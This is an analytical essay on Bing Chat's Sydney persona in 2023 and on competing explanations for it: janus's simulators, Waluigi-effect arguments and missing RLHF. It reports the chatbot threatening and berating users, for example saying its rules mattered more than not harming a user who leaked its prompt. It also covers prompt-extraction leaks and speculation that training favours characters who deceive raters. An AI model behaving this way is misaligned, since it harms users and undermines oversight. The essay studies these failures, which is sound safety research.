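# Bing's Sydney as read by janus and the cyborgism writers

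## What was Bing's Sydney, and what did janus mean by a simulacrum?

Sydney is the name of a persona that Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat showed to some of its first users in February 2023. Microsoft had built the chatbot into its search engine, Bing, to answer questions and look things up on the web. It usually did that, but in some conversations it quarrelled, made threats or declared its love. One user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. Bing Chat replied that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." The blogger Zvi reprinted that exchange, with many others from the same week, in *AI #1* (2023).

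Microsoft described such replies as a problem of tone. The pseudonymous researcher janus, who posts on Twitter as repligate, saw in them a character with dispositions that a patient observer could study. Some writers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, shared this view. Their evidence is mostly screenshots, forum comments and tweets. Nobody can now rerun the conversations, since Microsoft appears to have withdrawn the last public access to the model in August 2024.

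### From a test in India to a five-turn limit

The name Sydney predates the incident. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft called it "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" and said it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) reports that public tests inside Bing followed in a small number of countries in 2021.

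On 23 November 2022, a week before the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot. Gupta quoted its replies, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". The programmer Simon Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), quoted another: "I am perfect and superior. I am enlightened and transcendent." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble what users met three months later. If they are genuine, the chatbot was hostile before the press covered it, so Bing Chat's habit of finding articles about itself cannot fully explain the hostility. Microsoft seems to have overlooked the warning. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (2023) quotes an executive who tweeted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback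 of this type" and later conceded that his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group on 7 February 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model, which Microsoft confirmed in March was GPT-4. On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, published the instructions that Microsoft placed before every conversation. In them, Microsoft introduced the chatbot as "the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search", called it Sydney at the start of most rules, and told it not to disclose that name. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the text was genuine.

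On LessWrong, one commenter nevertheless called the published versions fake. janus answered that they had reproduced the text many times, and that it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which text memorised in training would not do. The commenter then narrowed the objection, saying that a Microsoft manager had mentioned example dialogues missing from the published versions. They can both be right on these points, because the leak is good evidence that the instructions contained the published text but poor evidence that they contained nothing else.

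Another early user, Marvin von Hagen, posted the same rules on Twitter on 9 February. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. Its web search found his tweet, so the model's input now included a report that he had exposed its rules. Bing called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and said that "my rules are more important than not harming you". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected this and other cases in a LessWrong post that week.

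The fullest record is a two-hour conversation on 14 February, which the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* and published as a complete transcript. The chatbot opened with a greeting from "Bing" and refused to give its code name. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of themselves that people hide and repress, and asked the chatbot to describe its own, "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot began its answer with a disclaimer that Roose's column does not quote, "Please remember that this is not the real me", and then listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. This is a fairly ordinary answer to the question he asked.

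The chatbot's behavior in the second hour is harder to attribute to Roose's questions. It wrote "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you", and kept returning to the subject. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and links, but later pleaded for his love again. Roose wrote that the declaration came out of nowhere. Zvi pointed out that Roose had asked for a secret the chatbot had never told anyone, which rather invites a confession. That explains the first declaration, but is a weaker explanation for an hour of them while Roose was trying to change the subject. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system to test its limits, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the length of the chat might have contributed.

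Microsoft acted on that suspicion on 17 February by limiting users to five turns per session and fifty per day, having explained that long sessions could confuse the model. It also rewrote the instructions so that the chatbot refused to discuss life, existence or sentience and ended conversations when it disagreed with a user. By June, Microsoft had raised the limit to thirty turns per session.

### How developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot

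The arguments about Sydney depend on a few terms from AI training. A base model is a neural network trained only to predict text. Software splits a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. At each position, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero when *p* = 1 and large when the network confidently predicted a different token.

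A program writes with such a network by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the network again on the longer text. The result may be a sonnet, a forum argument or a page of a tax manual, depending on how the text begins. An opening question may be followed by an answer or by more questions, since the training data also includes lists of questions.

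Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both change a model's weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as dialogues in which an assistant answers politely. In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's own answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

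A system prompt is the text that a company puts before every conversation, such as the rules that Liu published. Microsoft called Bing's the metaprompt. The prompt becomes the beginning of the document that the network continues, and doesn't change the network's weights.

### A law and the things that obey it

janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and drew it from long use of base models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Earlier writers on AI risk had sorted imagined AI systems into agents, which pursue a goal, oracles, which answer questions, and genies, which carry out orders. janus argued that GPT-3 is none of these.

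A base model makes a poor oracle because its training favours likely text over true text. In one case that janus relays, a user got the correct answer only after telling the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself. The objection to calling it an agent is more fundamental. Reinforcement learning produces agents by judging actions by their consequences. A base model in training only predicts the next token of existing texts, so it takes no actions and is not rewarded for steering a text towards some outcome.

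janus instead compares GPT to the laws of physics. The laws of physics determine, with some randomness, what follows from the present state of the world, and GPT determines, also with some randomness, which token follows the text so far. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student's lack of knowledge and not to the laws of physics, even though every stroke of the pen obeyed them. janus calls the law the *simulator* and the people, objects and scenes that arise under it *simulacra*.

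Suppose a base model repeatedly continues a text that begins "Dear landlord, about the rent you asked for on Monday". In one run the next words are "I am so sorry", and a contrite tenant promises the money by Friday. In another they are "How dare you", and the tenant threatens to sue. The weights and the opening line are identical in both runs. The wish for forgiveness and the wish for a fight belong to the tenants, not to the model, which would have continued either letter equally well. Every later prediction depends on those first few words, so an apology is improbable on the line after "How dare you".

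janus states the general claim as the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. It follows that a menacing character is weak evidence of a menacing model. A pleasant character is equally weak evidence of a safe one.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, later reviewed the essay and judged its core thesis wrong. The word "simulator" suggested to him that the network predicts text by simulating the writer forward in time, and much text prediction cannot work that way. His example was a text containing a hash, a code that is easy to compute from an input but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the input itself. The writer had the input first, so re-enacting the writer's thoughts from left to right does not help predict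 the hash. Habryka had also seen readers conclude from the essay that language models could never surpass people at certain tasks, though the models have since done so.

Defenders replied that he was attacking a claim the essay does not make. They said the simulation is the text as it grows, one token per step, and that the essay leaves open how the network computes each step. In a later review of the essay, janus similarly wrote that it "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that its contribution was to supply words for them. This defence works, but if *Simulators* is mainly a vocabulary, then calling Sydney a simulacrum describes it without yet explaining why it behaved as it did.

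A second gap is that the essay concerns base models and lists as an open question how RLHF and similar methods would change their behaviour. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offered an answer in January 2023, a few weeks before Bing Chat appeared. He had assumed that RLHF turned GPT from a simulator into something that really answers questions. A remark by the blogger nostalgebraist persuaded him that ChatGPT was GPT simulating one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". Alexander reasoned that if trainers penalise bad characters and reward good ones, they get a simulator that only plays the good one. ChatGPT's statement that it is a language model happens to be true, but the same training could have made it say it was Darth Vader.

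Alexander supported this with argument and examples but ran no experiments. Applied to Bing, his view implies that Sydney was another character the same network could play, and that Microsoft's training had failed to rule it out.

### Why base-model users saw a character

janus's published work from before Sydney also includes a post that popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models, meaning a trained model's tendency to give the same few outputs where a base model would vary. In the month of Bing Chat's launch came a research proposal, *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus. Its subject is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI planned to hand much of that research to automated assistants. Dupuis and janus thought this dangerous, because every improvement to such an assistant is also a step towards an autonomous agent that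 people might fail to control. They proposed to leave base models as they are and let a human supply the goals.

Their main example of how to do this is Loom, a program that janus built. It generates several continuations of a text and displays them as branches of a tree. The user steers by picking a branch, perhaps changing a word, and generating again from there. The proposal treats the usual complaints about base models as advantages, because their variability yields surprising ideas and they can take on almost any point of view. It also acknowledges that much of the evidence for the method is anecdotal, and that the same tools could speed up the development of dangerous systems. A small field formed around these ideas. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the field, lists two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, that took up cyborgism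 that year.

*Cyborgism* differs from Alexander on what tuning does. It argues that fine-tuning and RLHF gradually make a model more goal-directed, until the user is dealing with the preferences of an opaque agent. Alexander attributed the goals to the character, not the simulator. Someone who accepts the *Cyborgism* view has more reason to treat Sydney's apparent wishes as a fact about the trained network.

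In an appendix, janus describes how the habit of studying characters began. In 2020 janus started spending hours a day with GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and continued for about six months. The work was mostly "historical simulations" that kept sliding into surrealism or horror, and janus retried or edited any passage that damaged the personalities in them. The largest tree of texts ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch to about 300. janus generated between a handful and a hundred continuations before choosing one. Few people had this kind of experience, but it is one person's, without controls, and janus conceded that GPT-3 had given little direct help with alignment research.

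People with this background were used to seeing a persona take hold partway through a conversation. ChatGPT had given them little to watch because it stayed in the role of one cautious assistant. But Sydney's long runs of near-identical sentences looked like "classic baseline GPT behavior" to the independent writer gwern, whose comment Zvi reprinted. These people also read Bing's system prompt like the first page of a story and asked what sort of character it implied. Versions of the rules barred Sydney from discussing sentience or disagreeing with users, and janus asked what anyone had expected except a Sydney that "needs to be so constrained in the first place" and that probably hated its chains.

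That reasoning helps explain why a resentful character might appear. But a base model's characters change with the prompt, and unconnected users who asked Bing Chat quite different questions kept posting conversations with what looked like the same Sydney. Either the system prompt shared by all their chats caused the similarity, or training had made the model tend towards this one character.

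## Did Sydney have dispositions of its own?

janus thought the model was mostly responsible, and said so in February 2023 in the comments under Evan Hubinger's LessWrong post. A user called lc had written there that most such failures are "cheesy", because a person has tried hard to make the AI misbehave. janus answered that this would usually be their assumption about GPT models too, but that Bing often turned hostile when nobody was coaxing it. It had "an attractor for defensive and borderline-personality-esque behavior".

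An attractor, in this usage, is a pattern of behaviour that a model tends to fall into from many starting points and then keep. The starting points that lead to the same attractor form its basin. In tweets that Ben Thompson reprinted in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, janus guessed that there are "discrete basins" and that Sydney was one of them. The claim concerns the kind of hostility Bing showed as well as how often it was rude. janus called the flavour of that hostility "really particular and consistent", and thought it came mostly from the model, perhaps with help from the system prompt, and not from what the user typed.

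### Poked or programmed

janus accepted that many users had provoked the chatbot. Some had called it "kiddo" and suggested that something was wrong with its behaviour. Others had it look up a person who had posted about prompt injection, the trick of overriding a chatbot's instructions with text of one's own. janus compared this to saying things that one knows will upset a mentally ill person, and wrote that Bing was "being poked rather than programmed". The user who had typed "kiddo" then explained in the thread that they had meant it kindly.

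The argument rests on comparing Sydney with other assistants. According to janus, none of these prompts would cause remotely similar behaviour in ChatGPT or in Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. To make either of them malicious, a user basically had to ask for an evil character, and often had to trick the model into playing it.

If that is right, the user's words alone cannot explain the threats, since the same words had a different effect on the other two chatbots. But the comparison doesn't help to tell whether Bing's weights or its system prompt was responsible, because those chatbots differed from Bing in both. janus also offered the comparison as a judgement from experience, without side-by-side transcripts.

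Elsewhere janus described the character as a "high-strung yandere with BPD and a sense of self", full of indignation and fear. A yandere is a stock figure in Japanese comics and animation whose love turns obsessive and violent. BPD is borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and fear of abandonment. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* (2023), a LessWrong post, objects that the description is too judgmental and that Bing hates it, but offers no better one. janus replied that the tone was humorous and expressed great respect for "this entity".

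The same post goes further than janus on a more important point, suggesting that the network itself may be using a naive, childish character as a front for manipulating people. One commenter objected that a character can have intentions and a style while the model that produces it has no goals, and added that users could still get Bing to play quite different characters. The second remark also limits janus's claim, because it means a determined user could get Bing out of the Sydney basin, if Sydney was one.

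### How often Bing turned hostile

The best-known evidence is the post under which janus was commenting, Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). Hubinger began a list of cases there on 15 February, which grew to eleven cases. He accepted only cases with screenshots. He could not be certain that all were genuine but was fairly sure, because they shared failures and a repetitive style that he thought a person would find hard to fake.

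Hubinger said he had chosen cases in which Bing did what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. A critic replied that most such cases must be dull, like invented sources, and that hostile replies were therefore "wildly overrepresented" in the list. Hubinger answered that ChatGPT also invented sources, whereas threats to users were new. That is a good reason to publish the list, but a list chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common the threats were. At least three of the eleven cases also involve prompt injection or text about Bing. In one, a user removed the mention of Bing from a passage about it and asked for a translation, and Bing found the original and wrote an offended reply.

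Selecting hostile screenshots distorts how often Bing appears hostile more than it distorts the kind of hostility. The collectors could have found obscenity or cold sarcasm, but they repeatedly found injured innocence, in which Bing claimed that it had behaved well, that the user had not, and that the user ought to apologise. This supports janus's view, though less than it seems to, because by mid-February users were copying one another's prompts and shared an idea of what a good Sydney screenshot looked like.

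The complaint from India in November 2022 doesn't have that problem, since there was no famous Sydney yet to imitate. Willison quotes the chatbot telling the user "You are either ignorant or stubborn", and notes its obsession with a fictional battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) quotes "You are either desperate or delusional" from the same period. One LessWrong commenter described the same mannerism in the February chats, where the chatbot kept repeating a stock phrase with small variations.

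The Star describes the Sydney of those complaints as an older model that Microsoft had tested before the February release. If it ran on a different network from the released version, the resemblance is evidence against GPT-4's weights as the source of the character and for something both versions shared, such as the name, the instructions or the dialogues Microsoft used for fine-tuning. But Microsoft was also testing an early GPT-4 in India that winter. If that was the system in the complaints, the two chatbots may have had nearly everything in common.

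Several hostile exchanges began with harmless requests. Willison recounts that the quarrel about *Avatar 2* started with "where is avatar showing today". Bing agreed that the date was 12 February 2023 but still maintained that a film due in December 2022 had not come out. In the version that Fortune (2023) printed, it eventually advised the user to start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Another user, who had tried Bing only about four times, reported that it became defensive and suspicious when asked about ASCII art (pictures made from keyboard characters). One bad conversation in four is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate between 1 and 80 per cent, and people with four pleasant conversations had less reason to post.

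One commenter had used Bing for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly, curious conversation, and remembered it becoming defensive only once, during a discussion of "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of text known for making GPT models malfunction. The commenter thought many people would have reacted as Bing did in the screenshots, and that it was perhaps no worse than a "normal-ish, but insecure human". This is closer to janus's view than it sounds, because an insecure person may be pleasant all week and still be disposed to take offence when someone raises a sensitive subject.

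One of the sore points has some independent confirmation. On 13 February, a Reddit user reported that Bing became very hostile when asked to look up articles about its leaked instructions. According to Wikipedia's article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, the technology site Ars Technica then confirmed this for itself.

Thompson had less luck, and his account is valuable because he reports his failures. Other people's prompts never seemed to work for him. When he asked Bing about von Hagen, whom it had threatened, Bing called von Hagen friendly and said it was not bothered. It stayed polite for many more turns. It wrote several paragraphs about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend that its rules did not apply, and these vanished from the screen before he could save them.

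In a new session, Thompson sympathised with the chatbot and got it to invent an AI that was its opposite, which it named Venom. By janus's standard this is programming. Later he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise, and it told him "I don't think you are a good person" and said it was ending the conversation. That looks much more like a poke. Thompson also found that the Sydney persona took effort to reach, and that a web search mid-chat tended to bring the ordinary Bing back. This roughly fits janus's idea of basins, with two stable characters and some effort needed to move between them. It is a weaker claim than saying Bing became hostile from almost any starting point.

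### What the leaked rules could explain

How much of this to attribute to the system prompt depends on what the prompt contained. Besides the missing example dialogues, gwern, the commenter who had called the leaked versions fake, pointed out that they mentioned abilities Bing could not have had, including commands that seemed to let it edit itself. He concluded that the leaks were useless as evidence, because even a true statement in them might only be a good guess by the model, which could make up a plausible rule and present it as a quotation.

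janus thought one could separate the real text from the invented text by asking for it in different ways and seeing what varied. Text that is actually in the prompt should come out the same each time, as it had in janus's own repeated attempts, which showed no sign of a web search. During the argument janus found an example conversation with a "Human A" in the prompt, at first only in summary and later word for word. This confirmed gwern's point that the published versions were incomplete, while showing that careful questioning could recover some of the missing part.

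BGR reported that Microsoft had confirmed the rules and that its director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, described them as "part of an evolving list of controls". Her description fits the change janus had noticed after an update, but the confirmation does not establish that every line in every leak was authentic.

The missing dialogues matter because a few sample exchanges with a touchy or over-familiar assistant could shape Sydney's tone more than a page of rules. The rules' wording also appeared in Bing's replies. Bing told Thompson three times that the rules were "confidential and permanent", and a LessWrong commenter attributed that phrase to the prompt because Bing used it even where permanence was irrelevant.

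The commenter who distinguished the character from the model also reported an informal test. Given a prompt similar to Bing's, code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, refused a request much as Bing had refused the translation. There is no transcript, and refusing a request is much milder than making a threat. Still, if a different model became defensive under similar instructions, the system prompt explains more of Sydney's behavior than janus allowed by saying "maybe".

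### Intent, stories and long chats

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to treating the threats as evidence of misalignment. Language models often produce text that has no connection with reality, and he saw no reason to think threats were different. He argued that a model can write "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any computation inside it representing the user or a way of killing. Similarly, a sentence about its rules does not show that it has rules. He thought text that actually harmed someone, or that the model had optimised to cause harm, would be better evidence.

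One commenter replied that this was too confident, because nobody had a principled way to tell such empty text from planning. The commenter would still have bet against an intention, but thought nobody could say that the threats did not "at all imply" one. Another argued that a threat is evidence of intent if someone who means harm is more likely to make it than someone who doesn't, even if real intent is rare. Wentworth's side pointed out that actors make threats as part of their work, and doubted that real murderers announce their plans. Others argued that the distinction would matter less once models could act. A model that has just written a threat predicts its next words from a text containing that threat, and if those words control a robot or send requests over the internet, a convincing performance could do real damage.

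Wentworth seems right that the screenshots are poor evidence of a plan to hurt anyone. One reader devised a test in which the user warns Bing that seeing a certain actor's name would lead to the user's death, then provokes it. Another tried about five conversations like this. Bing became annoyed and ended the chat in most of them, and it never wrote the name. So few conversations prove little, but they suggest a character that sulks and ends the conversation. Janus's claim doesn't depend on intent, because a tendency to produce a certain kind of text under certain conditions can be studied from the text, whatever is or isn't going on behind it.

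Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bing was acting out "a kind of story it's seen before" and had not developed goals of its own. He stressed that he had no inside information and that acting out a story could still be dangerous. janus also made this point about danger in reply to a similar argument, citing two twelve-year-old girls who attempted a murder inspired by Slenderman, a character from internet horror fiction.

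The two hardly disagree about Sydney's nature, since a simulacrum is a character in a text. Karnofsky's guess leaves open who chose the story. One LessWrong commenter thought the user did, because the chatbot recognises from someone's style of questioning that they want something weird and supplies it. This explains much of Roose's conversation reasonably well, but it is a poor explanation of the quarrel that began with an ordinary question about cinema times.

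Microsoft explained Bing's behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), a blog post about the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of fifteen or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company said that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it. It reported that 71 per cent of ratings for the AI-powered answers were favourable, but gave no figure for hostile chats. janus called the post "mindbogglingly insane" for discussing live sports scores while ignoring what had alarmed the public.

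The point about length has some merit. janus once trained a small GPT model on records of chess games, and it played respectably until a game ran long, when it began to make nonsensical moves, probably because it lost track of the position. But losing track explains nonsense better than it explains indignation. Mirroring explains indignation better once a quarrel is under way, because the conversation then contains angry text, much of it Bing's own, and more anger is a likely continuation. It also fits Thompson's first session, where he was courteous and Bing mostly was too. But mirroring cannot explain why Bing started a quarrel with a user who had only asked about a film, so it may be a good account of why Bing stayed in the attractor but not of how it got there.

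### The experiment that was missing

A fairly simple experiment could have separated the effects of the model, the prompt and the user. An experimenter would write a fixed set of openings with scripted follow-ups. Some openings would be neutral, such as the cinema question, some friendly and some needling. The experimenter would send each one to Bing several hundred times in fresh sessions, with web search off so that Bing could not find articles about itself. Half of the sessions would include Microsoft's complete instructions and half would include none. A further set of sessions would give the same instructions to ChatGPT's model. Raters who did not know which setup produced each transcript would score it for hostility and, separately, for resemblance to Sydney.

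If the weights were responsible, the injured tone should remain when the rules are removed. If the prompt was responsible, the tone should disappear with the rules and appear in ChatGPT when it is given them. If users were responsible, the neutral openings should produce almost none of it under any condition. A mixture is quite possible, such as a model that becomes defensive only when its instructions give it something to defend. The number of sessions matters because the behaviour may have been rare. 300 sessions without a hostile reply would show only that the true rate is probably below 1 per cent.

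Outsiders could repeat the opening of a conversation, as Thompson did, but they could not remove the rules or stop Microsoft from updating the system between attempts. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Microsoft publish each conversation's random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so that others could reproduce the conversation. Microsoft and OpenAI had the model and the full prompt, but neither appears to have published a comparison of this kind.

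## Why did Sydney turn hostile, and was RLHF to blame?

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could run that experiment, so people argued from what they knew about language models and what Microsoft let slip. janus and Cleo Nardo, another LessWrong writer, attributed the hostility to the kind of character that a list of rules implies. gwern thought Sydney was hostile because Microsoft had skipped part of its training.

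### What a list of rules implies

janus expected Bing's rules to produce a character who resented them. The inference behind this is that people rarely forbid something that nobody does, so the line "Sydney may not disagree with the user" is evidence to a text predictor that somebody saw a need for the rule.

janus later described this as a warning, but its wording, "What did people think was going to happen", places it after the event. The timing of the rules is a problem too. Microsoft seems to have added the ban on discussing sentience, which janus also cited, only around 17 February, so it can't have caused the earlier quarrel about *Avatar 2*. The rules that Liu published did tell Sydney to keep its name secret, which may suggest a character with something to hide, but that is a thinner basis for resentment.

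Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, posted on LessWrong on 3 March 2023, turns the idea into a general claim that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. In Nardo's example, a prompt has Alice tell Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees and adds "Boo France". Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might take Bob at his word, or might suspect a dystopia in which Bob secretly loves croissants and is deceiving the breakfast police. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a luigi and the secret rebel a waluigi, after Luigi and his spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games, and thinks the model's Bob is a weighted mixture of both.

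Nardo gives three reasons for expecting the rebel, and regards them as versions of one explanation. One reason, which is close to janus's point, is that rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. If a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, its users have probably been discussing them.

Another reason is that once a character has been specified, its opposite takes little extra information to specify. Nardo measures this information in bits, as S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to character X. A polite, honest, helpful assistant takes many bits, mostly to specify its traits. Its opposite reverses those traits, which takes only a few more bits. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a restatement from September 2023, writes the claim as S(waluigi | luigi) ≪ S(waluigi).

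Suppose a rude and devious assistant takes 30 bits to specify from scratch, but only 10 once the prompt has described the polite one. That description raises the rude assistant's probability enormously, from about one in a billion to about one in a thousand, but it's still unlikely.

Nardo's remaining reason is that stories have antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, a kind couple who love dogs soon meet Cruella de Vil, who is cruel and wants fur. The example shows how a model could infer from a hero that a villain will appear. But Cruella is a separate person, so Nardo needs a further argument to show that the hero becomes the villain.

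### Luigi, Waluigi and the letter B

Nardo also conjectured that waluigis are attractors, meaning that over a long enough conversation the chatbot will become a waluigi and remain one. A polite reply does little to rule out a secret rebel, since a rebel can stay polite for as long as it likes. But a single insult permanently rules out a sincerely polite character, who would never insult the user.

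Nardo cited Hubinger's list of chats as evidence, since Bing turned rude in them but never turned polite again. However, Hubinger had picked those chats for their bad behaviour, and other records show Bing recovering. It gave Roose sensible advice about rakes between declarations of love, and Thompson found that a web search tended to bring the ordinary Bing back.

Several commenters objected to the probability argument, and one of them worked through a toy case. Luigi always outputs the letter A. Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability. The model starts out giving each of them a probability of one half. Luigi is certain to produce a run of *n* A's, and Waluigi does so with probability 1/2ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the probability of Waluigi after *n* A's is

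(½ × 1/2ⁿ) / (½ × 1/2ⁿ + ½) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

The probability that the character is Waluigi is 1/3 after one A and 1/1025 after ten. Each further A makes a B less likely. The chance that a B ever appears is 50 per cent, the same as the initial probability that the character was Waluigi, so collapse is not certain.

Another commenter made the conjecture work by assuming that the model sees only the last ten outputs. Even if all ten are A's, its probability for Waluigi is still 1/1025. The chance of a B at each step is therefore at least 1/2050, so a B comes eventually. The commenter also assumed that Waluigi produces only B's after his first one. The last ten outputs then always include a B, so the model never returns to Luigi.

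Nearly all of the original 50 per cent falls within the first ten outputs. A run that produces only A's in those ten needs roughly another 1,400 outputs for an even chance of a B. Real models could take in thousands of tokens, and some Sydney users met hostility within a few turns, when the whole conversation probably still fitted in the model's input. Short memory is therefore a poor explanation of those quarrels. Explaining them requires a substantial probability of Waluigi at the start, which Nardo offers no way to calculate. One commenter remarked that such shifts seemed to come sooner than memory limits would suggest. Another, who had never seen one happen, suspected that people had cherry-picked the quick examples.

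Nardo conceded that the critics might be right about the maths and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. Nardo had meant that the luigi's share of the mixture grows slowly and can shrink again, whereas the waluigi's share can jump to 100 per cent in one token. Even after others had proposed the memory argument, Nardo wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable", because a model may first get stuck in some other pattern, such as repeating one word endlessly. Nardo also accepted that some characters only pretend to be bad, but guessed that they made up a small part of the mixture.

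One commenter complained that the evidence for the effect came largely from Bing, which might have been badly fine-tuned, while fine-tuning seemed to have made ChatGPT more robust. Someone replying in the same exchange asked Nardo to register predictions and then test base and fine-tuned models blind.

### A GPT-4 in a hurry

Gwern, too, blamed bad training. In a 17 February comment on Hubinger's post, he asked why Sydney was so different from ChatGPT, and proposed that it was an early GPT-4 that had never had RLHF.

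gwern saw OpenAI and Microsoft as wary partners. He thought OpenAI would have handed over a copy of the model, but not its store of human ratings or its working RLHF software. ChatGPT had come out only two and a half months earlier, and Microsoft wanted to launch before Google did. RLHF is notoriously hard to get working, whereas any team that can train a model at all can fine-tune one on sample dialogues. An engineer with that deadline, gwern argued, would fine-tune.

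This would also explain how the conversations went wrong. Fine-tuning on good dialogues teaches a model what to write while a conversation is going well, but gives it little practice in recovering from a quarrel. Each bad reply becomes part of the text that the next reply continues, so the errors build up. In RLHF a model learns from judgements of its own replies, and gwern thought this was why ChatGPT tended to recover. The smaller signs he noticed were that Bing repeated itself in ways that human raters would presumably have penalized, and that it would attempt unrhymed poetry, which ChatGPT generally refused to write.

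The deadline is the weaker part of the argument. gwern noted that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he saw the model in the summer of 2022, which would have given Microsoft about six months to prepare. The user in India complained about a rude Sydney a week before ChatGPT came out, so a rush to answer ChatGPT cannot have caused that episode.

gwern found support in a talk by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for Microsoft's new models. Bird described working with OpenAI to improve the model "through fine-tuning", and using the model to play a hostile user in thousands of test conversations with Bing. She never mentioned RLHF. gwern thought this made the answer almost obvious, since a model with RLHF would not have produced thousands of violations so easily. But Bird spoke of thousands of "potentially harmful" conversations, not of thousands in which Bing failed.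 Her silence counts for something in a fairly detailed talk, though people also use "fine-tuning" loosely to include RLHF.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive who had tweeted that testers sent no complaints of this type, also tweeted that in long chats the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next line instead of replying. A base model would continue a script that way, but Parakhin attributed the fault to a problem with the tags that mark the speakers, which could confuse a model with RLHF too. Around 1 March, when someone asked what Bing's new mode selector changed, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" among other things. gwern took the phrasing as a hint that RLHF was new. Parakhin's answer is good evidence that Microsoft had models with RLHF by March, but weak evidence about the model that users had met in February.

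The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training. OpenAI expected "inaccurate or bizarre responses" and said that reducing them would take time. This is the strongest evidence for gwern's claim that Microsoft skipped RLHF, because it doesn't rely on interpreting anyone's silence. He called it further proof, but the newspaper's sources didn't specify what kind of training they meant.

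When Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing ran on GPT-4, gwern added to his comment that Sydney was now confirmed as a "non-RLHFed GPT-4". Microsoft had confirmed only that the model was GPT-4. gwern had been right about that, although an anonymous tip had made him doubt it before the confirmation. The best reading is probably that Sydney had little or no RLHF, but this remains an inference.

gwern's account and janus's are compatible. A model with little training beyond text prediction is the kind most likely to treat its instructions as the opening of a story, as janus's argument requires. The missing RLHF could then explain why needling upset Sydney and not ChatGPT. It cannot by itself explain why Sydney sounded wounded rather than, say, bored. For that gwern looked to old chatbot dialogues that Microsoft might have used for fine-tuning, and to the articles about Sydney that Bing's own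 searches fed back to it.

### Could RLHF have made it worse?

Nardo took nearly the opposite view of RLHF, suggesting that it "might be making the chatbots worse" and that this would explain Bing. Nardo argued that RLHF penalises characters who misbehave in front of the raters, so a secret rebel who behaves well under observation gets good ratings and survives along with the sincere assistant.

A critic asked how the training would strengthen the rebel. A character who is polite in training and later rants about toaster ovens would also have earned good ratings, yet nobody worries about that character. If two characters would have written the same replies throughout training, the ratings give no reason to favour either.

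Nardo suggested imagining a thousand simulacra whose trainers kill the ones that behave badly, while the rest see this and become deceptive to stay alive. Commenters answered that training doesn't work like that, because each step adjusts a single set of weights and the network does not hold a population whose members can watch one another.

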